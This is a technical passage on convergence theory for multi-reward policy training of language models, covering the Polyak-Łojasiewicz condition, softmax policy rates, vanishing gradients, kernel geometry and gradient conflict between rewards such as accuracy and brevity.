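Even with sensible weights, training can produce a poor model, because gradient ascent may stall far below the highest weighted score. The expected score V isn't concave in the parameters, so the standard guarantee against stalling doesn't apply. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is a common substitute for concavity. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published a version of it in 1963, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) gave it its name in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. They compared it with the alternatives then in use and found none that was weaker and still guaranteed fast convergence to a global optimum.

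### The condition and its convergence rate

Write V* for the highest expected score that any parameters can reach or approach, and call V* − V(θ) the gap. V satisfies the PL condition if there is a constant μ above zero such that, for every θ,

½ ‖∇V(θ)‖² ≥ μ (V* − V(θ))

Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the gradient is nonzero wherever the objective is below its maximum, so there are no suboptimal local maxima where gradient ascent could get stuck.

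To get a rate, we also need V to be smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. A move from θ to θ⁺ then satisfies

V(θ⁺) ≥ V(θ) + ⟨∇V(θ), θ⁺ − θ⟩ − (ℓ/2) ‖θ⁺ − θ‖²

Gradient ascent with step size 1/ℓ sets θ⁺ = θ + ∇V(θ)/ℓ. Substituting this, and then applying the PL condition, gives

V(θ⁺) ≥ V(θ) + ‖∇V(θ)‖²/(2ℓ) ≥ V(θ) + (μ/ℓ)(V* − V(θ))

Subtracting from V* turns this into a statement about the gap:

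V* − V(θ⁺) ≤ (1 − μ/ℓ)(V* − V(θ))

Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, which optimisation researchers call linear convergence. With μ/ℓ = 0.01, the gap halves about every 69 steps.

Karimi and colleagues give the example of x² + 3 sin²(x), which satisfies the minimisation form of the condition with μ = 1/32. Its curvature varies between −4 and 8, so the function isn't convex, and ℓ is 8. The ratio μ/ℓ is therefore 1/256, and the guaranteed halving time is about 177 steps.

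The proof uses exact gradients, whereas policy training estimates them from samples. If the mean squared length of the sampled gradients stays below C², Karimi and colleagues prove that, with a small constant step size α, the expected gap after k steps is at most

(1 − 2μα)^k · (starting gap) + ℓC²α/(4μ)

The first term still shrinks at a linear rate, but the second shrinks only if the step size does. Ten years later, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, conceded that a fixed C contradicts the PL condition over an unbounded space, because the condition forces gradients to grow without limit. Replacing that assumption with a bound on the variance of the sampled gradients repairs the result.

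### Convexity and gradient domination

Convexity and the PL condition overlap, but neither implies the other. The function x² + 3 sin²(x) satisfies the PL condition without being convex. The function x⁴ is convex but fails the PL condition, because half its squared gradient is 8x⁶, which falls below any fixed positive multiple of x⁴ as x approaches zero.

When μ is small, linear convergence can be slower for many steps than the rate for a general convex problem, where the gap after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The machine-learning researcher Francis Bach raised this objection at a 2015 workshop where Karimi and colleagues presented their work. Suppose μ/ℓ is one in a million and the gap starts at 1. After 1,000 steps, the PL guarantee is a gap of 0.999, while a guarantee of 1/k gives 0.001. The PL guarantee becomes better only after about 17 million steps.

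Gradient domination is a weaker inequality, in which the gradient norm itself bounds the gap:

‖∇V(θ)‖ ≥ c (V* − V(θ))

The difference between gradient domination and the PL condition matters near the maximum. If the objective is 0.0001 below its maximum, gradient domination with c = 1 allows a gradient norm as small as 0.0001, while the PL condition with μ = ½ requires a norm of at least 0.01. (Some researchers use "gradient domination" for a whole family of such inequalities, including the PL condition.)

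Write δ for the gap and repeat the smoothness argument. One step now guarantees only

δ⁺ ≤ δ − (c²/(2ℓ)) δ²

Taking reciprocals shows that 1/δ rises by at least c²/(2ℓ) per step, so after k steps the gap is at most 2ℓ/(c²k). The table compares the two guarantees for a starting gap of 1, with ℓ = 1, μ = 0.01 and c = 0.1.

| Target gap | Steps under the PL condition | Steps under gradient domination |
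|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 229 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 458 | 19,800 |
| 0.001 | 687 | 199,800 |

Under the PL condition, each further tenfold reduction in the gap to the optimum takes another 229 steps, whereas under gradient domination it takes about ten times as many steps as all the earlier progress combined.

### Adding two well-behaved objectives

Suppose a developer knows that each objective satisfies the PL condition by itself. It would be convenient if their weighted sum did too, but Karimi and colleagues list the failure of this property among the main criticisms of the condition. An example with two variables shows what can go wrong. Take two losses to minimise:

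f_1(x, y) = (y − d(x))² and f_2(x, y) = y², where d(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x + 1

Both losses have a minimum of 0. For f_2, half the squared gradient is 2y², which is twice the loss. For f_1, it is 2(1 + d′(x)²) times the loss, where d′ is the slope of d, and so at least twice the loss. Both losses therefore satisfy the condition with μ = 2.

For any given x, the sum f_1 + f_2 is lowest at y = d(x)/2, where it equals d(x)²/2. The function d has two dips, and so does the sum.

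| Point | x | f_1 + f_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | −1.04 | 0.24 |
| Pass between the dips | 0.08 | 2.02 |
| False local minimum | 0.96 | 0.84 |

If gradient descent starts in the right-hand dip and takes small steps, it stops at 0.84, although it would have reached the minimum of either loss if run on that loss alone.

For any positive weights, the lowest value of w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 at a given x is d(x)² · w_1w_2/(w_1 + w_2), so changing the weights doesn't move the false minimum from x = 0.96. A false minimum can also occur when the losses don't conflict. If we drop the final 1 from d, the curve y = d(x) crosses the line y = 0, so both losses can be zero at once, but their sum still has a false minimum near x = 0.96, with a value of about 0.04.

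Showing that a model easily learns helpfulness and harmlessness in separate runs therefore does not prove that it can learn their sum. Anyone who relies on the PL condition to prove convergence has to establish it for the weighted sum itself.

### Softmax policies

Expected scores have more structure than arbitrary losses. However many rewards it combines, s gives each completion one number, and V is the average of those numbers. A result that holds for every possible score therefore holds for every choice of weights.

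Take a single prompt and a softmax table, with one logit per completion, and let y* be the completion with the highest score. The derivative of V with respect to the logit of y* is π(y*)(s(y*) − V), and s(y*) equals V*. A gradient is at least as long as any of its components, so

‖∇V‖ ≥ π(y*) (V* − V)

This inequality is gradient domination, except that the constant is replaced by a probability that changes during training. A softmax gives every completion some probability, so the right-hand side is positive whenever the gap is positive. Adding rewards therefore cannot create a local maximum that isn't global for a tabular softmax policy, unlike in the example with two losses.

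If N completions tie for the best score, Mei and colleagues replace π(y*) with the total probability of the tied completions divided by √N. They also show that the dependence on this probability is unavoidable. Suppose three completions score 5, 4 and 4, with probabilities 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5. The gap is 0.998, almost as large as it can be, but the gradient's length is only about 0.0024.

The stronger PL condition fails even with two completions. Suppose they score 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better one. The gap is 1 − p and half the squared gradient norm is p²(1 − p)², so μ can be at most p²(1 − p). This bound is 0.125 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.01. It approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so no positive μ works for every p.

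More generally, the PL condition cannot hold for any smooth model with bounded scores if its parameters can take any value. Following the gradient downhill from a policy below the best lowers the score at a rate of ‖∇V‖², which under the PL condition is at least 2μ times the gap to the best score. The gap would then grow exponentially and eventually exceed the whole range of the scores, which is impossible. A PL result for policy training must therefore either confine the parameters to some region or let μ vary.

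### Convergence rates and plateaus

For scores between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that V is smooth in the logits with ℓ = 5/2, and they use a step size of 2/5. Let c be the lowest probability that y* has at any point in training. The calculation for gradient domination then gives, after t steps,

V* − V ≤ 5/(c²t)

(Their main theorem has 1 in place of 5, but the proof gives 5.) They also show that c is always above zero, so gradient ascent with exact gradients reaches the best score from any starting point.

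If training starts with K equally likely completions, the probability of y* never falls, so c is 1/K and the gap is at most 5K²/t. With three completions, 4,500 steps guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token completions, and the same guarantee then requires about 3 × 10²¹ steps.

For any step size up to 1, the gap is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best scores. Better proofs could therefore improve the constant but not the 1/t rate.

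The dependence on c also appears in experiments. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on three completions with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best completion.

In the slow run, the second-best completion starts out five times as likely as the best one. Its logit initially has a derivative of 0.038, compared with 0.009 for the best completion, so it comes to dominate first. The average score then rises to about 0.9, leaving the best completion with an advantage of only 0.1 and a very small probability. Once the third completion has become negligible, raising the best completion's probability from 0.1% to 50% takes about 12,700 steps, and raising it from 0.01% to 50% takes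 about 125,000. During this plateau, a developer would see a good, steady score and might reasonably conclude that training had finished.

KL steps, which are the same as natural gradient steps in a softmax table, escape much faster. Each one raises the log-odds of the best completion over the second-best by the step size times 0.1, however rare the best completion is. With a step size of 0.4, going from 0.1% to 50% takes about 173 steps. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that natural gradient ascent converges linearly when the gradients are exact.

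Sampling can reverse the ranking of update rules under exact gradients. The same study shows that when each update uses one sampled completion, with positive rewards and no baseline, natural gradient ascent has a positive probability of settling permanently on an inferior completion. Each update makes the sampled completion more likely, and the increase is larger the rarer the completion was, so a few unlucky draws can make a mediocre completion so common that the policy hardly samples anything else. Ordinary gradient ascent makes smaller moves and still converges to the best score in probability. The study also proves that, without outside information about which completion is best, no method can both converge with certainty and converge faster than 1/t. GRPO subtracts a baseline and samples a group, so the failure result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a good reason not to judge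 an update rule by its convergence rate under exact gradients.

### What a KL penalty adds

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on y*. This requires infinitely large logits, and the objective gets flatter as the policy approaches that limit. A KL penalty moves the optimum to finite logits, where every completion keeps some probability and the objective curves downwards in every direction that changes the policy.

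The resulting inequality follows from the closed-form solution for the penalised goal. If π* is the best penalised policy, the gap in the penalised objective is exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). Let u(y) be log(π(y)/π*(y)) minus its plain average over all completions, and let π_min be the probability of the least likely completion. Standard properties of the softmax then give two bounds:

gap ≤ (β/2) ‖u‖² and ‖gradient‖ ≥ β π_min ‖u‖

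Eliminating ‖u‖ leaves

½ ‖gradient‖² ≥ β π_min² · gap

This inequality has the squared form of the PL condition, with β π_min² in place of μ. Mei and colleagues prove it for an entropy bonus, which corresponds to a uniform reference model, and the same proof works for any reference model that gives every completion nonzero probability.

They also show that, with an entropy bonus, π_min stays above a positive constant c throughout training. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2αβct), which is much faster than a 1/t rate. The step size α can be as large as 1/β, and at that size the bound halves every 0.35/c steps. With three completions and c = 0.1, it halves every three or four steps.

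For long text, the improvement still gives no useful guarantee. The least likely of K completions has a probability of at most 1/K. For completions of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, 1/K is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so even in the best case the bound takes more than 10⁴⁶⁹ steps to halve. The constant in the squared inequality is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰ times β.

Real training is not that slow. The bound covers the worst possible direction in a table where each completion has its own logit, whereas a language model starts from pretraining and each update changes many related completions together. The theorem doesn't explain why RLHF works in practice.

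The penalty also changes which policy is optimal, so π* isn't the policy with the highest unpenalised score. One remedy is to train with the entropy bonus first and then switch it off. By then y* is the most likely completion, so c is at least 1/K in the second stage. The number of steps in the first stage grows like e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

### Vanishing gradients in language models

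A softmax table leaves out the network. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, include it, and bound the gradient from above instead of below. For one prompt and scores between −1 and 1, they prove that

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 T J σ_s^(2/3)

Here σ_s is the standard deviation of the score over the model's completions, T is their length, and J is the largest norm of the logit Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next-token scores with respect to the parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the gap. If nearly all the probability is on completions with the same bad score, σ_s is close to zero, and so is the gradient, even though the gap is large.

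We can calculate the effect directly for a pass-or-fail score. If the model passes with probability p, the gradient is p times the average of ∇ log π over the passing completions, and its length is at most √2 · T J p. Suppose T is 100, J is 1 and the model passes once in a million attempts. The gradient's length is then at most about 0.00014, while the gap is almost 1, so any PL constant that covers this policy and prompt is at most about 10⁻⁸.

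PPO has the same problem. Its gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each batch and stays close to it while the policy has moved only a little. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam don't solve it either, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with little variation in reward still contribute almost nothing to that gradient. GRPO rescales each prompt separately, but only if the rewards in the sampled group vary. With a pass rate of one in 10,000 and groups of 16, about 99.8% of groups contain no pass.

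Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had a considerable number of prompts where the score was poor and barely varied. Reinforcement learning improved the scores on these prompts much less than on others. It also did worse relative to supervised training on the datasets where such prompts were more common. Poor exploration could have produced the same pattern, so they ran controlled experiments that removed this factor. Training was still extremely slow.

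Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus all failed to solve the problem. The entropy bonus's failure fits the calculation above, where its theoretical benefit depends on the least likely completion. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning worked much better, because it made good completions likely enough for the scores to vary. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. These models are old and weak by current standards, but teams that keep only problems of medium difficulty are dealing with the same issue.

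With several rewards, a vanishing gradient for accuracy is easy to miss, because a reward that still varies, such as brevity, can keep the norm of the weighted sum's gradient well above zero.

### Local results and convenient assumptions

The training objectives of neural networks generally have stationary points that aren't global optima, so they can't satisfy the PL condition everywhere. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge this and point to local versions of the condition, which hold only in a region of parameter space. Early local results required very wide networks, a squared-error loss and the ability to fit the training data exactly, but later work has relaxed all three requirements. These results help explain supervised training, where the data stay fixed, better than they explain policy training, where the model produces its own data.

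Some alignment theory assumes the PL condition. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) treats reward design and policy training as two nested problems. Its convergence proof assumes that the expected score satisfies the PL condition with a unique optimum, and that no eigenvalue of the score's matrix of second derivatives is close to zero. It justifies the PL assumption by citing earlier work on common kinds of policy, including work by Mei and colleagues. But the softmax result above is weaker than PL, because its gradient-domination constant varies. The other assumptions also fail for a softmax table, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the policy, so an optimum can't be unique and one eigenvalue is always zero.

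*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a local PL condition instead of assuming it. The paper studies SAIL, in which the model keeps generating pairs of answers during training and learns from preferences between them. SAIL treats β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the reward implied by the policy, and maximises the average log-probability that this reward gives to the preferred answers. This objective differs from the expected score V, but the policy again determines which answers the average covers.

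The policies are log-linear, meaning that each answer has a fixed feature vector and its logit is a weighted sum of the features. If the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the parameters stay within distance B of their starting values, the objective satisfies the PL condition as long as βB is below about 0.174. This region is too small to include a model that has learned a clear preference. Within it, the implied rewards of two answers differ by at most 0.35, so the model never gives either answer more than a 59% chance of being preferred.

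A strong enough penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one, extends the result to any chosen bounded region. The proof also requires every direction in parameter space to have some minimum effect on the policy, as measured by the Fisher matrix.

The convergence rate depends on one more assumption. Wu and colleagues can derive a smoothness constant ℓ from their other assumptions, but they find it too large for a meaningful rate, so they assume a sufficiently small one. How small it has to be is visible in their bound, where each step with step size α multiplies the expected gap by

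(ℓ/μ)(1 − 2αμ + α²ℓ²)

plus a term for sampling noise. The best choice of α makes this factor ℓ/μ − μ/ℓ, which is below 1 only if ℓ/μ is below about 1.62. In other words, the objective would have to curve almost equally in all directions. Standard results for strongly concave objectives don't need this restriction, so the conclusion may well survive a better proof, but a large ℓ/μ would still make convergence slow.

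To stay close to the theory, Wu and colleagues also trained only the last layer of three language models. With the best of three penalty strengths, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen answers rose from 1% to 4% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 16% to 23% for Phi-3 and from 5% to 13% for Llama 3 8B. The penalty seems to help, but the experiment doesn't test whether the PL condition is the reason. Even last-layer training doesn't quite match the assumed policies, because the proof requires the log of the probability ratio between two answers to be linear in the trained parameters. The next-token logits are linear in those parameters, but the model normalises them separately after each prefix. Two answers that begin differently therefore have different normalising terms, which make the log ratio nonlinear.

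## How the model's geometry affects conflict

A gradient step may raise accuracy in one language model and lower it in another, even when both produce the same answers with the same probabilities and receive the same rewards. This can happen because answers share parameters, and the network determines how strongly an update to one answer affects the others.

### The kernel formula

Take a single prompt and a small plain gradient step on the score, which moves the parameters by α∇V. To first order, objective m changes by α⟨∇V_m, ∇V⟩. With the average as the baseline, the policy gradient gives

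∇V_m = the sum over y of π(y) (r_m(y) − V_m) ∇ log π(y)

∇V = the sum over y′ of π(y′) (s(y′) − V) ∇ log π(y′)

where y and y′ each run over all completions. The inner product of the two sums is a double sum, so

change in V_m ≈ α · the sum over y and y′ of π(y) π(y′) (r_m(y) − V_m) (s(y′) − V) K(y, y′)

K(y, y′) = ⟨∇ log π(y), ∇ log π(y′)⟩

K is a kernel, a measure of similarity between completions. A step of size α along ∇ log π(y′) raises log π(y) by about αK(y, y′). The network enters the formula only through K, since the other factors are probabilities and rewards.

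For a softmax table, K(y, y′) is 1 if the two completions are the same and 0 otherwise, apart from terms that cancel in the double sum. This gives the earlier formula with squared probabilities. An exact KL step corresponds to a K of 1/π(y) if the completions are the same and 0 otherwise, which gives the covariance law. That law doesn't depend on the network because the idealised step can change each completion's probability directly.

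Suppose two models each give the same three answers to a maths problem with equal probability. One answer is long and correct, one is short and correct, and one is a short wrong guess. The developer trains both models with equal weights on accuracy and brevity. In model 1, each answer's logit is a separate parameter. In model 2, the short answers share parameters, so a step that raises one short answer's logit by 1 raises the other's by 0.9.

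| First-order change | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.019α | −0.009α |
| Brevity | +0.019α | +0.024α |
| Weighted score | +0.019α | +0.007α |

Only the short correct answer scores above average, so training makes it more likely in both models. In model 2, the guess also becomes more likely, and the long correct answer loses more probability than the short correct one gains, so accuracy falls even though its covariance with the score is positive (0.056). Accuracy would fall for any degree of sharing above 0.6.

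With many prompts, the double sum also includes pairs of answers to different prompts, which the covariance law leaves out. *TraPO* (2025) derives the effect of these pairs for GRPO. An update on one question changes the log-probability of an answer to another, and the change depends on how much more closely that answer's gradient aligns with the gradients of the first question's correct answers than with those of its incorrect answers. *TraPO* assumes that training on correct answers to one question raises the probability of correct answers to similar questions.

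### How brevity could spread between prompts

The gradient of log π(y) is a sum over tokens. Each term multiplies the logit Jacobian at a token's position by the difference between that token's one-hot vector and the model's predicted probabilities. K therefore depends on how the Jacobians at different positions overlap.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits this overlap into two parts. The first comes from training the last layer's matrix, which multiplies a feature vector, the network's numerical summary of the text so far, to produce the logits. If a training step on this matrix raises a token's logit in one context, it also raises that token's logit in another context, in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors. The second part comes from training the layers that compute the features.

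Feature vectors from different texts are often similar, so the last layer separates contexts poorly. Tomihari measured an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B. Suppose training on an easy problem raises the logit of the token that ends an answer. If the feature vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.66, the change to the last layer also raises that logit in the middle of a hard problem, by about two thirds as much. Other tokens in the batch may offset this, and the earlier layers can learn to distinguish the two contexts. Tomihari uses the similarity to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident and less varied, not to explain conflict between rewards.

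*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) derives a related result for whole answers. Under its assumptions, the last layer's kernel is the product of two similarities, one between the answers' hidden activations and one between their gradient directions. Two answers therefore barely affect each other through this layer if either similarity is close to zero.

K changes during training, but perhaps not by much. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel grows or shrinks during fine-tuning while its direction stays fairly stable. If this also holds for training on several rewards, a measurement taken before training could remain useful for a long time.

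### Getting stuck because of shared features

The kernel formula describes one training step. To study whole training runs, theorists use log-linear policies, where a completion's logit is the inner product of its feature vector φ with θ. Exact gradient ascent always reaches the best score when the policy is a softmax table, with a separate logit for each completion, but it can fail to when completions share features.

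*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives examples with four completions and only two parameters. The table combines two of these examples, using rewards invented so that the two weightings produce the original scores.

| Completion | Features | r_1 | r_2 | s with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | s with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
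| 1 | (0, −2) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 5 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Completion 1 is best under both weightings. Both runs start at θ = (6, 8), where the model writes completion 4 about 98% of the time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gradient ascent moves to completion 3, then 2, then 1, over millions of steps. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it stops at completion 3, which scores very well on one reward and badly on the other.

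The logit of completion 3 is θ_2 and that of completion 1, the best completion, is −2θ_2, so every step that raises the logit of completion 3 lowers that of completion 1 by twice as much. Under the first weighting, the model can still move away from completion 3 by way of completion 2, which scores higher than completion 3 and depends on the other parameter. It can't do this under the second weighting, because completion 2 then scores lower than completion 3. The weights can therefore determine whether training gets stuck even when they don't change which completion is best.

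Neither natural nor plain gradient ascent is reliable for every set of features. With the original features, natural gradient ascent reaches completion 1 under both weightings, and needs only 85 steps under the first. But if completions 1 and 2 swap features, natural gradient ascent gets stuck under the first weighting, while plain gradient ascent succeeds.

Mei and colleagues also show that success depends more on whether some linear function of the features can rank the completions in the same order as their scores than on how closely such a function can match the scores. The error of the closest match is the usual measure of whether features are good enough, but it doesn't predict success. It is about 14.2 in the run that succeeds and 14.3 in the one that fails.

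Their original theorem combined this ranking condition with a second one, that each feature vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other. They later found a counterexample. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the second condition. If completion i scores higher than both j and k, and φ* belongs to the best completion, they require

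⟨φ_i − φ_j, φ* − φ_k⟩ ≥ 0

with strict inequality if i is the best completion or if j and k are the same. In other words, a step that favours i over j must not reduce the best completion's lead over k. In the table, the first weighting meets this requirement. The second doesn't, because favouring completion 3 over completion 2 reduces completion 1's lead over completion 2 (the inner product is −1).

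Lin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold and the scores are distinct, gradient ascent with a small enough step size reaches the best score from any start. With sampled completions, the gap to the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Nobody could check them for every possible completion of a language model, and the model's features also change during training. Still, the conditions show that sharing is harmful when progress towards a good answer makes the best one less likely.

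### When the shared part is too small

Sharing can also limit which outcomes a network can reach. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a linear network with a shared layer of q units and a separate output for each of M tasks, trained to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors. If q is at least M, every task can reach its lowest error at once, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the shared units.

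One shared unit amounts to a direction u of length 1. The network fits ⟨ŷ_m, u⟩² of task m's target, where ŷ_m is the best linear prediction for that task alone. Squaring discards the sign of the inner product, and each pattern of signs gives a different surface of outcomes, except that reversing every sign gives the same surface. M tasks therefore have 2^(M−1) surfaces, and a balanced outcome can lie in a valley where several of them meet.

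For example, suppose three tasks have best predictions of length 1 with pairwise inner products of −0.2. One direction captures 0.36 of every task, and no other direction does at least as well on all three and better on one. Three other directions each miss a different task entirely and capture 0.6 of each of the remaining two. These three directions average 0.4 on every task, so for any weights that sum to 1, at least one of them has a weighted sum of 0.4 or more. The first direction's weighted sum is always 0.36, so no weights select it.

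For one shared unit, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some best predictions can be reversed so that no two have a negative inner product. Under mild assumptions about the shape of the front, this condition is also necessary. The example fails it because reversing one prediction changes the signs of two of the three inner products and leaves the third negative. With M − 1 shared units, the same test applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. If the best predictions are random and symmetric around zero, the probability that the one-unit condition holds falls exponentially with the square of M, the number of tasks.

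Hu and colleagues tested the theory on SARCOS, a robotics dataset, by predicting three torques with one shared unit. These three tasks don't meet the condition. They fitted 100,000 models with random task weights, and the results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well. MGDA and a variant of it, both run to convergence with exact gradients, each found one balanced outcome in the empty middle. A single outcome from each method doesn't show that either can cover the front.

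Language models can face the same competition for limited capacity, and a small network may fail to represent a good compromise whatever the weights. The rest of the result carries over less well:

- **Shared answers:** In the linear network, each task has its own output, so a wider shared layer removes the conflict. In RLHF, all the rewards score the same answer, and no amount of width makes an answer both long and short.
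- **Sampling:** Choosing at random among the three unbalanced networks gives an average of 0.4 on every task, better than the balanced network. Hu and colleagues propose this kind of randomisation as a remedy. A language model already samples its answers, so it has the same remedy if it can represent the mixture.
- **Setting:** The proofs cover linear networks with squared error and shared inputs, and only the cases of 1 and M − 1 shared units. Hu and colleagues themselves say that the success of plain sums in modern networks needs a new theory.

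### Does geometry explain the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3?

Lu and Jiang suggest that geometry is one reason accuracy fell on their Qwen2.5 models and mostly rose on Qwen3. They prove a convergence theorem for training on a combined score, in which the PL constant depends on the logit Jacobian and on how well the gradients of different tokens align. They didn't measure these quantities on any model, because the Jacobian terms take too much compute. They also tried to align the token gradients during training by projecting them towards a shared direction, but this brought no gain.

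The measured gradients are weak evidence against the idea. A small gradient step on a weighted sum can lower accuracy only if gradients conflict. The measured gradients include the full effect of K, yet they rarely conflicted, even in models that lost accuracy. Because of sampling noise and AdamW, this doesn't rule geometry out.

A stronger objection is that three runs of Qwen3 1.7B started from the same network, and so with the same K, but had different results. With REINFORCE and equal weights, accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak as answers shrank to about 210 tokens. With COVER, it fell only 0.04, and with GRPO and equal weights, the model showed no interference. The model's initial geometry therefore can't be the whole explanation.

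Response length fits these results better. Qwen3 8B's final answers were several times as long as those of the other large models. With a moving pass mark for brevity, a model that starts with long solutions can keep shortening them for a long time and still have room to work out the answer. But starting length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B also started with long answers and ended with very short ones. Length and geometry may also be parts of the same explanation, because K determines how far brevity learned on one problem spreads to others. Training every model with the same fixed length limit would help separate their effects.

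**Starting accuracy** had no simple relation to whether a model later lost accuracy. Models that did started anywhere from 0.02 to 0.74, and Qwen3 8B, which improved, started in between. The larger models are also hard to compare because they didn't all train on the same problems or with the same weighting method. For base models, starting accuracy is a misleading measure of ability because an answer counts as correct only if it is in a box. The rapid early gains of Qwen2.5 1.5B suggest that it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to box its answers.

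The probability of good completions on each problem may matter more than average accuracy, because a model that solves most problems at least occasionally gets an accuracy signal from more of them. The probability of the best completion also appears in the PL constant of Lu and Jiang's theorem, so a measured difference in that constant could come from the starting policy rather than the Jacobian.

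**Pretraining** could affect all of these factors. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B both fell from their peak accuracy despite very different starting points, which is consistent with a cause in their shared pretraining. But model families differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training data. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Qwen3 1.7B mostly improved while Qwen2.5 7B got worse.

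### Measuring the geometry directly

*GUPO* (2026) compared the gradients from different questions within GRPO batches and found a negative cosine in 262 of 563 pairs, or 46.5%. Yu and colleagues compared a reward gradient with the gradient for imitating a teacher model, using Qwen3 1.7B on a shopping task, and found a negative cosine in 48.2% of batches. Unrelated noisy gradients would conflict about half the time, so these percentages mean little without the size of the cosines. But removing the opposing part of the gradient raised success in five of Yu and colleagues' six comparisons, by 1.5 to 15.9 percentage points. This suggests that some of the conflict was real, though each comparison used only one training seed.

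When Fang and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, the few conflicts appeared late in training, and only in the two versions of their method that had raised both rewards the most. Such conflicts are expected in theory near the Pareto front. At a maximum of a weighted sum of two objectives, the weighted gradients cancel, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero.

A single cosine for the whole network can also hide conflict in parts of it, because the total inner product is the sum of the layers' inner products. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) therefore takes models trained on several domains at once, measures cosines separately for each layer's attention and MLP modules, and identifies the modules with the strongest conflict.

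None of these measurements compares Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on the same rewards, but a developer could do so without computing the Jacobian. They could record the log-probabilities of a fixed set of answers, take one small gradient step on the weighted score for easy problems only, and measure the log-probabilities again. To first order, the changes give the combined effect of K on those answers. If short wrong answers to hard problems gained more probability in Qwen2.5 than in Qwen3, even when the two models started with similar pass rates and answer lengths, that would be direct evidence for the geometric explanation.
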